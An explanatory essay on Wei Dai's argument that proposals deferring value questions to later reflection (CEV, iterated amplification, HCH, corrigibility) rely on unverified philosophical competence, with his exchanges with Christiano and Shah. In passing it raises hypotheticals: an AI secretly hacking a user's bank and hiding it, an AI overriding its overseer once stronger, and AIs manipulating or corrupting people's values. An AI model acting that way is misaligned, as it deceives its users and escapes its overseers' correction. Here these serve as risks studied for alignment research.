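# Wei Dai's metaphilosophy objection to value extrapolation and AI-assisted reflection

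## Proposals that rely on later reflection, and Dai's objection to them

One aim of AI safety research is to make powerful AI systems pursue goals that are good for people. But people disagree about what is good, and often cannot say what they would want in unfamiliar circumstances. Several researchers have therefore proposed that developers build the AI first, designing it so that some later process of reflection settles the hard questions about values.

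Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography and digital currency, has argued since 2010 that these proposals depend on sound philosophical reasoning, which nobody yet knows how to specify or check. Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophical reasoning is, how it works and what makes it correct. Dai's argument was still under discussion in June 2026, when the research organisation Forethought interviewed him. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy* opens with the question of whether people need to solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AI with crucial questions about the long-run future.

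### Four ways of putting the question off

In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), under which an AI acts on what humanity would want if people knew more and had reflected longer. He gave the example of a man who asks for box A because he wrongly believes it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so handing him box A would follow his request without giving him what he wants. This case is easy because anyone can open the boxes and check. Extrapolating someone's view of justice is harder because the AI has to predict how that person would reason about it, so the outcome depends on the reasoning of idealised humans who exist only in the AI's predictions.

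In Paul Christiano's iterated amplification, a real person answers hard questions by splitting them into easier ones and giving those to copies of an AI assistant. Developers train a new AI to imitate the person working with these copies, then give the person copies of the new AI and repeat the process. This leaves the hard philosophical questions to be answered later, through human reasoning broken into small pieces.

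HCH is the idealised limit of amplification, in which a human answers questions by consulting further copies of the same arrangement, each of which can consult more copies. Nobody could build HCH, but researchers use it to think about what amplification would produce if every imitation were perfect. HCH's answer to an ethical question is whatever an enormous tree of people would arrive at, with each person thinking for a limited time about one part of the question.

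Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to accept correction and to keep its overseers (the people whose judgement it answers to) informed and in control. The designers of a corrigible AI don't have to decide what is valuable, because the overseers can correct it later. Actual humans still do the philosophy, though they may ask the AI for help.

### Why anyone can do philosophy at all

Dai's early writing on the subject concerned "Friendly AI", then the usual name for a very powerful AI that acts for humanity's good. Dai (2010), in *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, argued that its builders seem to have to choose between solving most of the outstanding problems in philosophy and solving metaphilosophy so that they can program an AI to do philosophy for them, with only decades for either. He was not optimistic, but metaphilosophy looked slightly easier to him, or at least fewer people had already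 tried and failed at it.

Most of the post is about why human philosophy works better than evolution gives us reason to expect. Dai's evidence is the history of probability and decision theory, in which people went from having no concept of probability to expected value, then to rules for revising beliefs in light of evidence, and then to the suspicion that even the best of those rules are wrong or incomplete. It is hard to see how a talent for this could have helped a forager or a farmer. Readers of the post disputed how much progress there has been. One argued that no new field had split off from philosophy in thirty years, and perhaps none in a hundred and fifty; another cited mathematical logic, utility theory and subjective probability as counterexamples. Several pointed out that a question stops counting as philosophy once somebody finds a method for answering it, which makes the record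 look worse than it is. The questions that matter to Dai's argument are those that still have no agreed method, and philosophical competence is the ability to reach sound answers to them, or justified uncertainty.

Intelligence does not guarantee this ability. Dai's example is an agent that maximises expected utility and learns by Bayes' rule. It begins with a prior, a probability P(h) for each hypothesis h about the world. When it sees evidence e it moves to

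P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

and then takes the action with the highest expected utility under the new probabilities. Dai gives the agent the "universal prior", which spreads its probability over everything a computer program could generate and favours shorter programs. He says that such an agent could never realise that its prior is wrong. He leaves out the steps, but they are short. Suppose the world contains a process that no program can compute. The prior gives that hypothesis a probability of zero, and since the rule multiplies by the prior, the probability stays at zero whatever the agent observes. A human physicist might eventually suspect that something uncomputable was going on. The agent would keep looking for a program, while remaining formidable at everything else.

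Dai adds that the agent could not see that Bayesian updating is sometimes the wrong thing to do. In a standard example from decision theory, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth $4,950 on average. An agent that updates on seeing tails concludes that paying would only lose it $100, so it refuses. Because the predictor foresees this refusal, the agent doesn't get the $10,000 when the coin lands heads.

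Dai offers three guesses about why humans, unlike that agent, can do philosophy. Nearly all possible minds may have the ability, with the utility maximiser a rare exception; evolution may have produced it as a side effect of selecting for something else; or humans may have been lucky. He did not know how to tell which is right. The answer matters to anyone planning to leave philosophy to a machine, because only the first guess gives much reason to expect the ability to develop without anyone deliberately building it in.

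He also notices that philosophical questions may not all be of the same kind. If the universal prior is wrong, that seems to be an objective truth, independent of the peculiarities of human minds, and an agent that cannot see it seems merely defective. In ethics, however, Dai finds it hard to do better than to identify morality with a large body of computation specific to human minds. Yet both are questions about what one ought to do, and a utility maximiser would neither ask them nor be moved by the answers. Dai does not explain this difference. It is a problem for any proposal that relies on later reflection, because a process might preserve every detail of human moral feeling and still get decision theory wrong, or the reverse.

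### Five routes and what is wrong with them

*Metaphilosophical Mysteries* does not discuss CEV or any other particular design. Dai turned to designs in *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"* (2013), which sorts the ways an AI's builders could deal with open philosophical problems. He extended the list in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), where the first three routes are his original ones and the last two are later suggestions from other people:

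1. People solve all the important philosophical problems in advance and program the solutions into the AI.
2. People come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that into the AI.
3. People program the AI to learn philosophical reasoning from humans, or to use simulated humans to solve the problems.
4. Everyone agrees to stop technological progress after AI arrives but before space colonisation, and humans, perhaps with AI help, spend thousands or millions of years on philosophy. This is the "long reflection".
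5. AIs are corrigible to their users. Some users care about getting philosophy right, and their AIs keep them safe and secure them a fair share of the universe until they do. Enough users care, and ignorance causes no disaster in the meantime.

In the 2019 post, Dai gives one general reason for doubting all five routes. Competition, coordination failures and what he calls human safety problems (roughly, ways that people's own values and judgement can break down) make it hard to complete any of them without something going wrong. He gives more specific reasons in various other pieces.

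Programming in the answers is hard. Philosophers have worked on some of these problems for centuries, and the builders would also have to foresee every philosophical problem the AI will ever meet. Dai could name a few, such as the implications of an agent being copyable, and he worried about the ones he could not name. His post *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* (2013) discusses the plans of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked. He argued there that, judging by past attempts to solve philosophical problems, a team that believes it has complete and correct solutions to a whole range of them is very probably mistaken.

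Dai thought that programming an AI with an understanding of philosophy, which the 2013 post calls the "white-box" approach, was perhaps the most promising option. So few people had attempted it that there was no strong evidence it exceeds human ability, but there was no visible progress either. One commenter doubted that the approach is distinct from the others, citing the Repugnant Conclusion, Derek Parfit's result that plausible principles lead to preferring a vast population with lives barely worth living over a smaller, very happy one. The commenter argued that philosophers reject this result because it offends their values, and that they can do so without breaking any rule of inference. An algorithm for philosophy would then need as input the values it was supposed to find.

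In the "black-box" approach, an AI uses human minds to do philosophy, by learning from humans or simulating them, and its builders never understand what doing philosophy consists of. Dai's example was "indirect normativity", an early scheme of Christiano's, and CEV, iterated amplification and HCH also fit the description. Dai's first objection is that people cannot easily test or debug something they do not understand. His second is that such an AI seems to need superhuman power before it can work out what its humans would conclude, so nobody can safely test it beforehand, and it is unclear why it would do no harm while it is powerful but not yet wise.

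A defender of black-box designs took up the point about timing in the comments. He suggested imagining that you are the AI and your overseer is a superintelligent alien with strange values. You could serve the alien quite well without being its equal, so an AI of human or lower ability could be tested in the same position. Dai agreed that while he was the weaker party he would behave well, avoiding anything the alien might find terrible and leaving it in control. But if the alien then raised his abilities above its own, he might decide that his model of its values was good enough to act on directly, and be subtly and disastrously wrong. The defender replied that a slightly weaker version of the AI would probably notice such a flaw before it affected a stronger version. That reply is reasonable for flaws that somebody would recognise once shown them, such as a security hole, but much less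 reassuring for a bad philosophical argument that everyone involved finds convincing.

Dai also objected in online comments that CEV seemed to borrow its working rules from preference utilitarianism, a moral theory he had come to suspect was seriously wrong. Those rules are that people should get what they want and that everyone counts equally. The reply was that CEV is not a moral theory, and that preference utilitarianism is the sort of thing CEV might output. That may be true, but someone still has to make ethical decisions about whose wishes to extrapolate and how to combine them before the extrapolation can begin.

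The long reflection requires nearly everyone to hold back at once, and Dai thinks it is fairly likely that they would have to do so for at least a century. More recently, however, he has argued for pausing AI development as soon as possible, and named work on metaphilosophy as one use for the time. With corrigible AI, he expects competition between providers to make AIs answer to their users. The outcome would then depend on how much ordinary users care about philosophy and on protecting them from value corruption, meaning changes in their values that they would reject on sound reflection.

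### What a wrong answer could cost

All this matters more because the open questions have practical consequences. In *Problems in AI Alignment that philosophers could potentially contribute to* (2019), Dai listed questions that had come up in his own thinking. He asked whether an AI should care much more about a universe that can support many more computations, and how two AIs that want to merge should combine their preferences. He also asked whether the result is likely to be good if people receive a share of the benefits of AI and use their own philosophical faculties to decide what to do with it, and what kinds of discounting, across time or space, are necessary or desirable.

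Discounting shows how much one of these can matter. Suppose an AI with control over large resources discounts the future at one per cent a year, a low rate by business standards. Since 1.01 to the power of 500 is about 145, the AI values one unit of welfare today as much as about 145 units five hundred years from now. It will therefore irreversibly use up resources that could have supported a far larger population later. The AI would not see this as a mistake to correct, because switching to a lower discount rate looks like a loss when judged by its current one.

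One reader of the list thought that much of it, including metaphilosophy, was already settled, with the disappointing answer that no argument for an ethical theory could ever be rigorous enough to show that the theory is correct. Even if that is true, an AI will still have some discount rate, and people will live with the consequences. Another reader wanted philosophers to examine amplification's assumption that thinking can be split into parts, and Dai agreed that this belonged on the list.

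### The objection in steps

Dai has not set the argument out formally in these posts. What follows is a reconstruction.

1. A good long-term future depends on getting many philosophical questions right, or at least on not getting them badly and irreversibly wrong.
2. Nobody has reliable answers to these questions now.
3. CEV, amplification and corrigibility therefore leave them to a later reasoner, which may be idealised humans, an AI trained on human reasoning, or real humans with AI help.
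4. The outcome then depends on whether that reasoner is philosophically competent, in circumstances very unlike any in which humans have done philosophy so far.
5. Nobody can say what makes philosophical reasoning correct in enough detail to verify this competence beforehand, or to recognise its absence afterwards.
6. So the success of these proposals rests on something that nobody can at present check.

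Dai objects to relying on luck when the stakes are existential. He does not claim that the proposals will fail, and his premises do not support that claim, since a reasoner nobody has checked may still reason well. In the discussion under the 2019 post, he put a "significant chance" on humanity getting lucky and finding that good enough answers for a pretty good future are not so hard to reach. A commenter there dismissed the list of routes as an argument from lack of imagination. Dai answered that he had never called the list complete, and that when people work on a problem for years and every approach they find looks difficult, that is useful evidence that the problem is hard. Another reader, William S, was persuaded that philosophy deserves more effort because large amounts of value are at risk, but not that a decent future is doomed without great progress in it. Dai did not insist that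 it was, and asked instead about the human safety problems, for which he could see few remedies other than a lot more philosophical progress.

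## Why Dai thinks philosophical reasoning cannot yet be copied or amplified

Developers might hope to copy philosophical competence from people even if nobody can check whether a reasoner has it. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai (2019) explains why he doubts this would work. He describes what people seem to be doing when they do philosophy, then asks how much of it a machine could learn by watching them.

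### A slow method for unfamiliar questions

Dai thinks the confusing questions that have no agreed method for answering them often arise from distributional shift, where a reasoner faces situations unlike those it learned from. Machine learning systems usually handle such situations badly. They tend to respond as confidently as ever and, in Dai's view, more or less at random.

People sometimes do better because they notice when their habitual judgments may not apply. Someone whose moral sense developed among family and neighbours may feel confused, rather than answer from habit, when asked whether insects matter morally, or whether torturing one person is worse than putting a speck of dust in the eye of each of a vast number of people. They can then use philosophical reasoning to try to extend their values in a principled way.

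One commenter thought a simpler mechanism would explain the confusion. A Bayesian agent that has seen a coin land heads 1,000 times is almost sure it always will. A single tail makes the agent uncertain again, which gives it reason to explore before it bets. This is a fair account of how an agent notices a problem, but it doesn't help an agent whose starting hypotheses leave out the right answer, as happened with the utility maximiser in Dai's 2010 post.

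Dai sees no reason to think any kind of problem is beyond philosophy, but philosophy is painfully slow. A person can spend a lifetime on one question without gaining much confidence in the answer, and humanity has spent thousands of years on some questions. Unfamiliar situations therefore still endanger people, even though they can use philosophy to deal with them. The slowness also explains why philosophy has been most useful for finding faster methods. Philosophers worked out how to do science instead of settling scientific questions one at a time, and they did something similar for logic and decision theory. Metaphilosophy would provide a faster method for doing philosophy itself.

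### No signal that the work is finished

A mathematician can end an argument with a proof. Finding it may take years, but others can check each step quickly. Dai compares this to NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can verify quickly. Philosophical arguments have no such stopping point, because a step that everyone accepts today may meet a counterargument tomorrow, which may meet another. Dai suggests that no fixed number of rounds may be enough to settle every philosophical problem. This is a problem for proposals in which two AIs debate in front of a human judge, since the debate may end before a counterargument that would have changed the judge's decision.

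Dai also compares philosophy to the General Turing Machine, proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. An ordinary Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, writes its answer and halts, so anyone watching knows it has finished. A General Turing Machine can edit its earlier output and doesn't have to halt. It solves a problem if it eventually stops editing and its final output is correct.

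Such a machine can solve problems that an ordinary one cannot. Alan Turing proved that no ordinary machine can work out, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. A General Turing Machine can write "never stops", run the program, and change its output to "stops" if the program does stop. It makes at most one edit and always ends up right. But while the program is still running, even after a billion steps, nobody can tell whether "never stops" is the final answer.

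A made-up example shows why watching for longer does not solve this. Two machines are working on the same yes-or-no question:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First machine | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Second machine | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

After seven steps, an observer has identical records for two machines with opposite final answers. Waiting a thousand steps doesn't help, because some other machine would match the record for a thousand steps and change its output on the next one.

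One case that fits this pattern comes from a commenter on Dai's post, who said that philosophers regarded knowledge as justified true belief for 2,300 years, until Edmund Gettier thought of counterexamples. Historians dispute how widely earlier philosophers held that view, but the example shows how late a revision can come. An answer's long survival is still some evidence for it, but how much depends on how often philosophers overturn old answers, and nobody has good figures for that.

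Dai's comparison also makes philosophy look more reliable than anyone has shown it to be. A General Turing Machine that solves a problem settles on the correct answer by definition, but nobody has shown that human philosophy settles on answers at all, or that different people would settle on the same ones.

### What a machine could learn from watching philosophers

Dai says that if a General Turing Machine were the only way to solve some very important problems, its owners would try to reverse-engineer and copy it. If they couldn't, they would put layers of protection around it. For philosophical reasoning, protection might mean a worldwide halt to technological progress, or AIs that take their goals from simulated humans living in a safe virtual environment.

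The owners could also train a machine learning system on the original's observable behaviour. Dai objects that the original may have an internal state that nobody can observe, which would make copying it very hard or impossible. Dai also argues that owners who do not understand the original have no good way to know whether the copy would converge on the same answers. For example, a system trained on the first seven steps in the table could copy either machine.

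To make the difficulty more concrete, *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* divides philosophical reasoning into three parts:

- A. The reasoner proposes new ideas, arguments and counterarguments, drawing them from some implicit distribution.
- B. The reasoner evaluates the ideas and arguments already proposed.
- C. In light of past arguments, the reasoner updates a hidden state, which changes how it proposes and evaluates from then on.

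Evaluation looks easiest to learn, because developers can collect many human judgements of arguments and train a model to predict them. Proposing is harder because training data is too scarce, and the hidden state is harder still because nobody can observe it. A philosopher who reads Gettier's counterexamples may start hunting for similar ones elsewhere and come to distrust neat definitions. An imitator can be trained on what the philosopher publishes afterwards, but not on the change in judgement that produced it. Dai was writing in early 2019. Whether language models have since learned more of this from human text is a separate dispute.

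Dai thinks there is some chance that training only the evaluator and having a computer search for the arguments it rates highest would work out well. But without a deeper understanding of metaphilosophy, he sees no reason to be confident that dropping the other two parts would avoid disaster, especially in the long run.

This example, which is not Dai's, shows one way that relying on an evaluator to filter arguments could go wrong. The evaluator accepts 99% of sound arguments and 1% of unsound ones. If people supply the arguments and half are sound, it accepts 495 sound arguments and 5 unsound ones out of every 1,000 supplied, so 99% of what it accepts is sound. If a search instead supplies 1,000,000 arguments, of which 100 are sound, the evaluator accepts 99 of the sound arguments and 9,999 of the 999,900 unsound ones. Only about 1% of what it accepts is then sound, although the evaluator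 has not changed.

The evaluator looked reliable because people had already filtered out most of the nonsense. A real search could do worse than these figures, because it would favour whatever the evaluator overrates, and the 1% error rate is for arguments that people made.

### How much of a task each overseer should see

Dai had already raised a related doubt about iterated amplification and HCH in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), a reply to Christiano. These methods may seem to avoid this problem because humans, or imitations of them, still do the reasoning. Dai's doubt concerns knowledge that people can use but cannot put into words.

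Dai uses translation as an example. Much of what a skilled translator knows is stored in the connections between neurons, and the translator can use it only when given the kind of input it was learned from, which is whole sentences in context. If a sentence is split among several people, none of them can fully apply that knowledge. Dai argues that being helpful while keeping the user in control works the same way. When he tries to do it himself, he builds a model of the user, uses it to interpret the request, and balances the request against the user's values and continued control, but he cannot say how he does most of this.

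Tasks are split up anyway for security, because a long message gives a hostile or badly trained system room to include something that misleads the overseer or changes the overseer's values. Christiano therefore proposed an "impoverished overseer" who can respond only to the billion most common queries. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows a billion three-word messages, and developers could in principle examine the response to every one. The same vocabulary allows 10^90 thirty-word messages, far too many to examine.

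Small pieces therefore limit manipulation but may lose the tacit judgement that large pieces preserve. Dai expected the impoverished overseer to be too literal and to miss ambiguities without realising it. His post is about understanding requests and being helpful, but the argument applies at least as strongly to philosophy. Someone judging an ethical argument may need to see all of it at once and feel that the conclusion is wrong before they can say which step is at fault.

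If Dai's three-part model is right, HCH may have a further difficulty. Each person in the tree passes on only a written answer, and every copy starts from the same state. If working on a question changes how a person judges arguments, that change is lost unless they can put it into words.

Dai considered letting the amplified system learn these skills from books, recordings and questions to people outside it, but he was not convinced. If the low-level overseers only carry out literal instructions, it is unclear what they add to ordinary machine learning on the same material. The same trade-off also applies to the people outside, since long exchanges might corrupt them and short ones would not convey enough.

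A commenter suggested preparing the overseers by training them in AI safety, giving them a manual on how to behave corrigibly, and trying to trick them into mistakes. Dai replied that if instructions let people who see only fragments detect ambiguity reliably, those people would be acting as "human transistors", and developers could program the instructions into a computer. Christiano answered that such a program might work but be far too slow, and that amplification could turn it into something competitive. He also thought that people working on small inputs could still do much more than hand-written code.

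### Christiano's answers

Dai imagined a user who asks an AI to make money, and an AI that secretly hacks into the user's bank without knowing that the user thinks this is wrong. Christiano replied that this is a failure of competence, and that it would be a failure of corrigibility if the AI hid the hack because it expected the user to object. He hoped to find a core of reasoning that gets better at modelling the user as developers amplify it, and never starts working against the user. Mistakes would then be tolerable as long as they were not severe enough to push the system out of a "basin of attraction", a range of starting points from which correction leads to good behaviour.

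Dai accepted that he had seriously misunderstood the term "corrigibility", but in his defence he noted that Christiano's *Corrigibility* lists helping users to "make better decisions and clarify my preferences" among the properties of a corrigible AI. Christiano explained that he had meant helping to the best of the AI's abilities, and he called Dai's post a reasonable but not decisive objection to his best guess about how amplification could work. Commenting on Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), Christiano also agreed that, if there is a useful concept here, it "has definitely not been pinned down yet".

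This clarification resolves the bank example better than it resolves the problem with philosophy. In the same discussion, Dai separated two risks. In the short run, an amplified system may learn people's values badly because it lacks the knowledge of human nature that people partly inherit and partly learn. In the long run, it may lack whatever allows people to improve their own ways of reasoning. Dai suggested that human metaphilosophy might involve changes in the brain that nobody can articulate and machine learning cannot easily capture. A year later, his 2019 model represented these changes as hidden state.

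Christiano replied that amplification did not have to solve the long-run problem. The system could admit ignorance or hand the question to another process. He acknowledged that moral progress might slow relative to other kinds of progress because nobody could automate it. He wanted an AI that could discuss that risk coherently with people and take reasonable precautions. Dai answered that the AI would still need enough metaphilosophical competence to know when to admit ignorance and whom to ask, or its user would need enough to overrule it.

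Christiano saw no reason to single out philosophical reasoning, since negotiating treaties and making laws are also important and machine learning might fail to capture any of these abilities. Dai replied that an AI that lacks skill in lawmaking can compensate by planning ahead or working out better methods, but it needs to understand values to plan well and needs metaphilosophy to judge new methods. Christiano still doubted that such a system would make a simple, systematic error like overconfidence, because an AI must already avoid catastrophic overconfidence to behave reasonably in the short term.

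Christiano's answer works better for questions that people already argue about than for questions that nobody has recognized as philosophical. An AI can identify free will as an unsolved problem without solving it. But if it treats its discount rate as an ordinary technical setting, it has no reason to express uncertainty about that rate, however much uncertainty it expresses about everything else.

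### Checking models against each other

A commenter on the 2019 post proposed a way to build confidence without a full theory. Developers would train successively better models of philosophical reasoning and test them on human reasoning held out of the training data. They would also compare the models with each other and with people reasoning under protected conditions. The models would not have to give identical answers, as long as each rated the others' answers acceptable and not disastrous. If this agreement held as the models improved, people could act on whatever most of them approved. The commenter was optimistic about this but admitted that the optimism was not well justified and was possibly the result of motivated reasoning.

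Dai thought developers could easily miss errors that nobody knew to test for. Every model could fail on whole classes of philosophical problems that nobody has recognised yet.

In the earlier illustration, the evaluator accepted 99 sound arguments and 9,999 unsound ones. If a second evaluator with the same error rates makes its mistakes independently, about 98 sound and 100 unsound arguments survive. After a third independent evaluator, about 97 sound arguments and one unsound one remain. But if the second and third evaluators make the same mistakes as the first, all 9,999 unsound arguments survive. Models that learn from the same human writing are likely to share many of their mistakes, and we cannot tell how many from the fact that they agree.

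Dai considered this plan much riskier than two alternatives. One is to understand philosophy at least as well as people now understand mathematics or science. The other is to put some of the best AI researchers and philosophers in a safe environment, with no time pressure and the freedom to delegate to other reasoning processes. The commenter doubted that anyone could specify a protected process and be completely confident that it would reach the right answers. Dai did not think the details looked hugely difficult, but he included "the right rules of social interactions" among the things to work out. His own account of philosophy also implies that nobody could tell when this group had finished. The second alternative does have the advantage of keeping the original reasoners, so nobody has to know whether a copy is accurate.

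### Whether the particular problems have to come first

Other commenters doubted that metaphilosophy is the easier place to start. One compared starting there to taking up metamathematics because one cannot understand mathematics. Another argued that people would first have to solve many particular problems in fields such as decision theory and epistemology. To be confident that running some computation would solve a hard philosophical problem, people would already need to know a great deal about that problem or similar ones. Automating a skill also tends to be harder than having it, as with walking, which people did long before they could program a robot to do it.

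The same commenter described how metaphilosophy might be solved. A community of philosophers would make large advances on many problems and notice that a few general techniques produced most of the solutions. If they then found reasons to expect those techniques to work on new problems too, the techniques would amount to a solution to metaphilosophy.

Dai thought their positions were close, though he gave more weight to other routes. He replied that understanding a general class of problems can be easier than understanding one member of it, just as programmers who know a good decision theory could build an AI that solves a complicated decision they barely understand. In response to the walking example, he said that humans already know how to walk, since they can do philosophy, though very slowly. That is a fair answer to the claim that the skill is missing, but it does not show that people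 can describe the skill, which is the difficulty the robot example was about.

Dai did not expect anyone to solve metaphilosophy before someone builds human-level general AI. He described the work as having a small chance of a large benefit. He also wanted someone to try because failure would be evidence that the problem is hard. He did not expect this evidence to be very persuasive, but without it he did not know how to persuade people to accept costly measures such as stopping technological progress.

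## The case for leaving philosophy to humans, and Dai's replies

Deferral means leaving philosophical questions to humans, or to humans helped by AI, after advanced AI exists. Its supporters think nobody has to solve metaphilosophy first, because people who stay in control of their AI systems can still change their minds about ethics after those systems start running.

### Keeping the questions open

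Christiano put this argument to Dai in a discussion of AI systems that learn what people want from their behaviour. Dai had said that computers help soonest with activities people understand mathematically, such as chess, so he expected moral philosophy to be one of the last to benefit. Christiano replied that the old case for doing philosophy first wrongly assumed that an AI's builders would have to lock in their answers when they built it. He accepted that ignorance would do some harm in the meantime, because people would still have to decide how to weigh haste against the risk of extinction, or how to bargain well. But he tentatively thought the total harm would be "modest over the next subjective century", meaning a hundred years' worth of thinking, which fast minds might finish in much less calendar time. He was much more confident that metaphilosophy and controlling AI are separate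 problems.

Christiano's definition of alignment separates an AI's motives from its mistakes. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), he calls an AI aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. An assistant that buys apples for an operator who prefers oranges is still aligned because, like the AI in Dai's bank example, it is only mistaken about what the operator wants. Christiano treats moral mistakes the same way. He thinks fixing them is "much less urgent" than getting the AI's motives right, and probably needs quite different techniques.

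Deferring to humans does not keep philosophy out of alignment entirely. Christiano says in the same essay that "what H wants", where H is the operator, is even harder to pin down than "trying", and that clarifying it is part of the alignment problem. He explained elsewhere that by "want" he means some idealisation that is hard to define. If the idealisation is whatever the operator would conclude after careful thought, somebody has to define careful thought. A defender of deferral can answer that a rough idea is enough to start with, as long as the AI keeps asking.

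In 2021 Christiano described how people might use the time. Suppose Alice and Bob are rivals. They could agree to stop competing until they have worked out what they want, but they would have to halt economic development as well as fighting, since either could give one of them an advantage later. Christiano's alternative is to let their AIs compete for them, earning money and keeping them safe, while Alice and Bob think at their own pace. Once they have reached a view, they tell their AIs what to do with the resources. He did not think deliberation could be completely separated from competition. Alice needs to hear Bob's arguments to think well, but Bob has a motive to slant them, and Christiano knew of no clean solution.

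In 2025, a philosopher who had moved to full-time AI safety work defended deferral by arguing that AI assistants with no philosophical agenda of their own would map the possible views in each debate, the serious objections to each view, the replies, and the objections to the replies. This would speed up philosophy, which is slow because each human philosopher fills in only a small part of the map and makes errors that successors cannot easily catch. The philosopher also doubted that anyone could settle these questions before advanced AI arrives. Derek Parfit spent decades on *On What Matters* trying to get other philosophers to agree about ethics, and very few did.

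Dai answered that the map grows exponentially and nobody knows how much of it a given problem requires. If every argument draws three replies, the tenth round of replies contains 59,049 arguments and the twentieth about 3.5 billion. Somebody has to choose which branches to follow, and philosophers who have read the same literature still disagree about what to conclude from it. Dai also expected many people to let the AI draw the conclusions for them, especially if new technology kept raising urgent questions. A good map would help where philosophers have gone wrong by overlooking an objection, but much less where they know all the objections and weigh them differently.

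### How a helpful AI could corrupt people's values

Deferral also depends on people's values surviving until they address the questions. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), Dai doubted that they would.

Dai began with an AI that sincerely tries to help. Machine learning systems are vulnerable to adversarial examples, inputs that make a system fail badly even though they may look normal to a person. He saw no reason to expect human values to be free of similar weaknesses. A helpful AI could give people so much power so quickly that their moral development fell behind, or create new pleasures that were like addictive video games but much harder to resist. If someone asked it for moral guidance, it could produce an argument that was wrong but extremely persuasive. An AI that tries many options and keeps the one its user likes best will also tend to find options that the user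 likes for bad reasons.

The comparison changed how Dai saw human failures. He had thought of them as something like software bugs, which show up in rare cases. He now thought people probably behave sensibly only within a small, hard-to-define range of situations, and badly outside it.

One commenter asked how a person's values could be wrong at all. An image classifier is wrong if it mislabels a picture of a cat, but there seems to be no outside standard for a person's values. The commenter expected to feel indifferent between two completely alien situations, not to rank them at random. Dai had no formal answer. He said that some values seem more arbitrary than others, so a value caused by a cosmic ray hitting someone's brain would count for less than one learned in childhood. He also suggested that people judge their mental models of situations, and that these models can be wrong. For example,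 an ineffective charity may attract donations because it gives donors the feeling of having helped. But those donors could discover that they had made an ordinary factual mistake. Dai needs a harder case, in which a person knows all the facts and their verdict still depends on which arguments they heard first.

Other people may also use their AIs to deliberately corrupt someone's values. An AI learning to manipulate gets clear feedback, because it can check whether the target has adopted the new values or started doing what the manipulator wants. An AI learning to protect someone has no comparable measure, since nobody can say exactly how manipulation differs from useful discussion. The protective AI could block all contact with the outside world, including with friends who might be repeating what another AI told them, but that would also stop the person's moral development.

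Dai therefore thinks that people who are unsure of their values are at a disadvantage. Someone certain that only the glory of their god matters can tell an AI to block every message that might change their mind, and in their own view they lose nothing. But someone who is unsure has to keep listening to such messages. AIs might avoid the contest by merging or making deals, but Dai expected the terms to reflect the existing balance of power, which would already favour people with simple values.

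### Which humans the AI should answer to

Christiano did not think any of this counted against corrigibility. He said designers can make an AI "corrigible by X" for any X they like, and if real people under pressure are a poor choice, they could choose idealised people in a safe environment. Dai asked whether iterated amplification could produce such an AI, and Christiano said yes. Christiano also agreed that people behave badly on some inputs, and that deliberating correctly is much harder than manipulating values. He described their remaining difference as "a mild quantitative disagreement" about how important and tractable the problems were. He was glad for others to work on value corruption, but his own skills were in alignment.

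Rohin Shah, who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, thought the analogy with machine learning was weaker than it seems. People can reason explicitly and often know what they don't know, so they should be able to notice when a situation is beyond them. Explicit reasoning has also worked far outside the environment in which humans evolved, whereas an image classifier can fail on a picture very close to its training data. Dai agreed that intuition and explicit reasoning can check each other, and that people feel confused when the two conflict. But he said both can be wrong in the same direction, and gave Nazism and cults as possible examples of the check failing without any help from AI. Shah agreed, on balance, that extremely persuasive wrong arguments probably exist.

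Another commenter trusted instinct more than reflection, because a gut feeling may stop someone with a grand theory of society from killing a whole class of people. Dai replied with the case of a player who discovers that a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. The player must decide whether it is acceptable to save the game and shut it down, and whether the answer changes if they never intend to resume it or if an identical copy is running elsewhere. Human instincts did not develop in response to cases like these. Leaving the game running is not necessarily the safe choice, since it may use resources that could do more good.

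Shah hoped that people could train the humans who supervise AI not to have these problems. Christiano pointed out that humans have two roles in his scheme. Some teach the AI to reason corrigibly, and developers could select and train those people carefully. Others are the users whose wishes the finished AI serves, and nobody can replace them with trained supervisors. Shah said he meant only the first group, so his remedy does little about Dai's main concern, that ordinary users' values will go wrong once the AI is working as intended.

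### Waiting until it is safe to ask

Shah and Dai returned to this in 2019 while discussing Dai's list of routes to a good outcome. Shah argued that if overseers are cautious enough and make the risk clear to a corrigible AI, it will take care not to corrupt their values. Dai replied that competition between companies favours AI that obeys its users, so the users would have to be cautious too. He added that if the companies kept control instead, their overseers would hold tremendous power, which itself corrupts people.

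Dai's other objection was that merely asking people about their values may corrupt those values. In a fast-moving world, a corrigible AI has to consult people about many things it is unsure of. Suppose it needs to know whether its overseer would approve of altering children so that they never feel envy (this example is not Dai's). To ask fairly, it has to describe such a life vividly and give the best arguments on each side. By the time the overseer answers, the question may have changed the values the AI was trying to learn about.

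Shah noted that such a question would presumably also corrupt someone who thought of it unaided, so AI is not the source of the danger. He suggested that the AI could hold back risky questions until it had helped its overseers complete a theory of value corruption. He also hoped that the overseers would keep most of the power and that broader governance would prevent users from seriously harming everyone else. He agreed that this concentration of power was a problem.

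Holding questions back works if the AI can recognise most of the risky ones without a theory of value corruption, and if it can wait. Dai had already said that otherwise a very conservative AI may be paralysed by indecision or have to make many poor decisions because they look safe, while a less conservative one may corrupt its user despite trying hard not to. The theory would also be philosophy, and the overseers would have to judge whether it was right.

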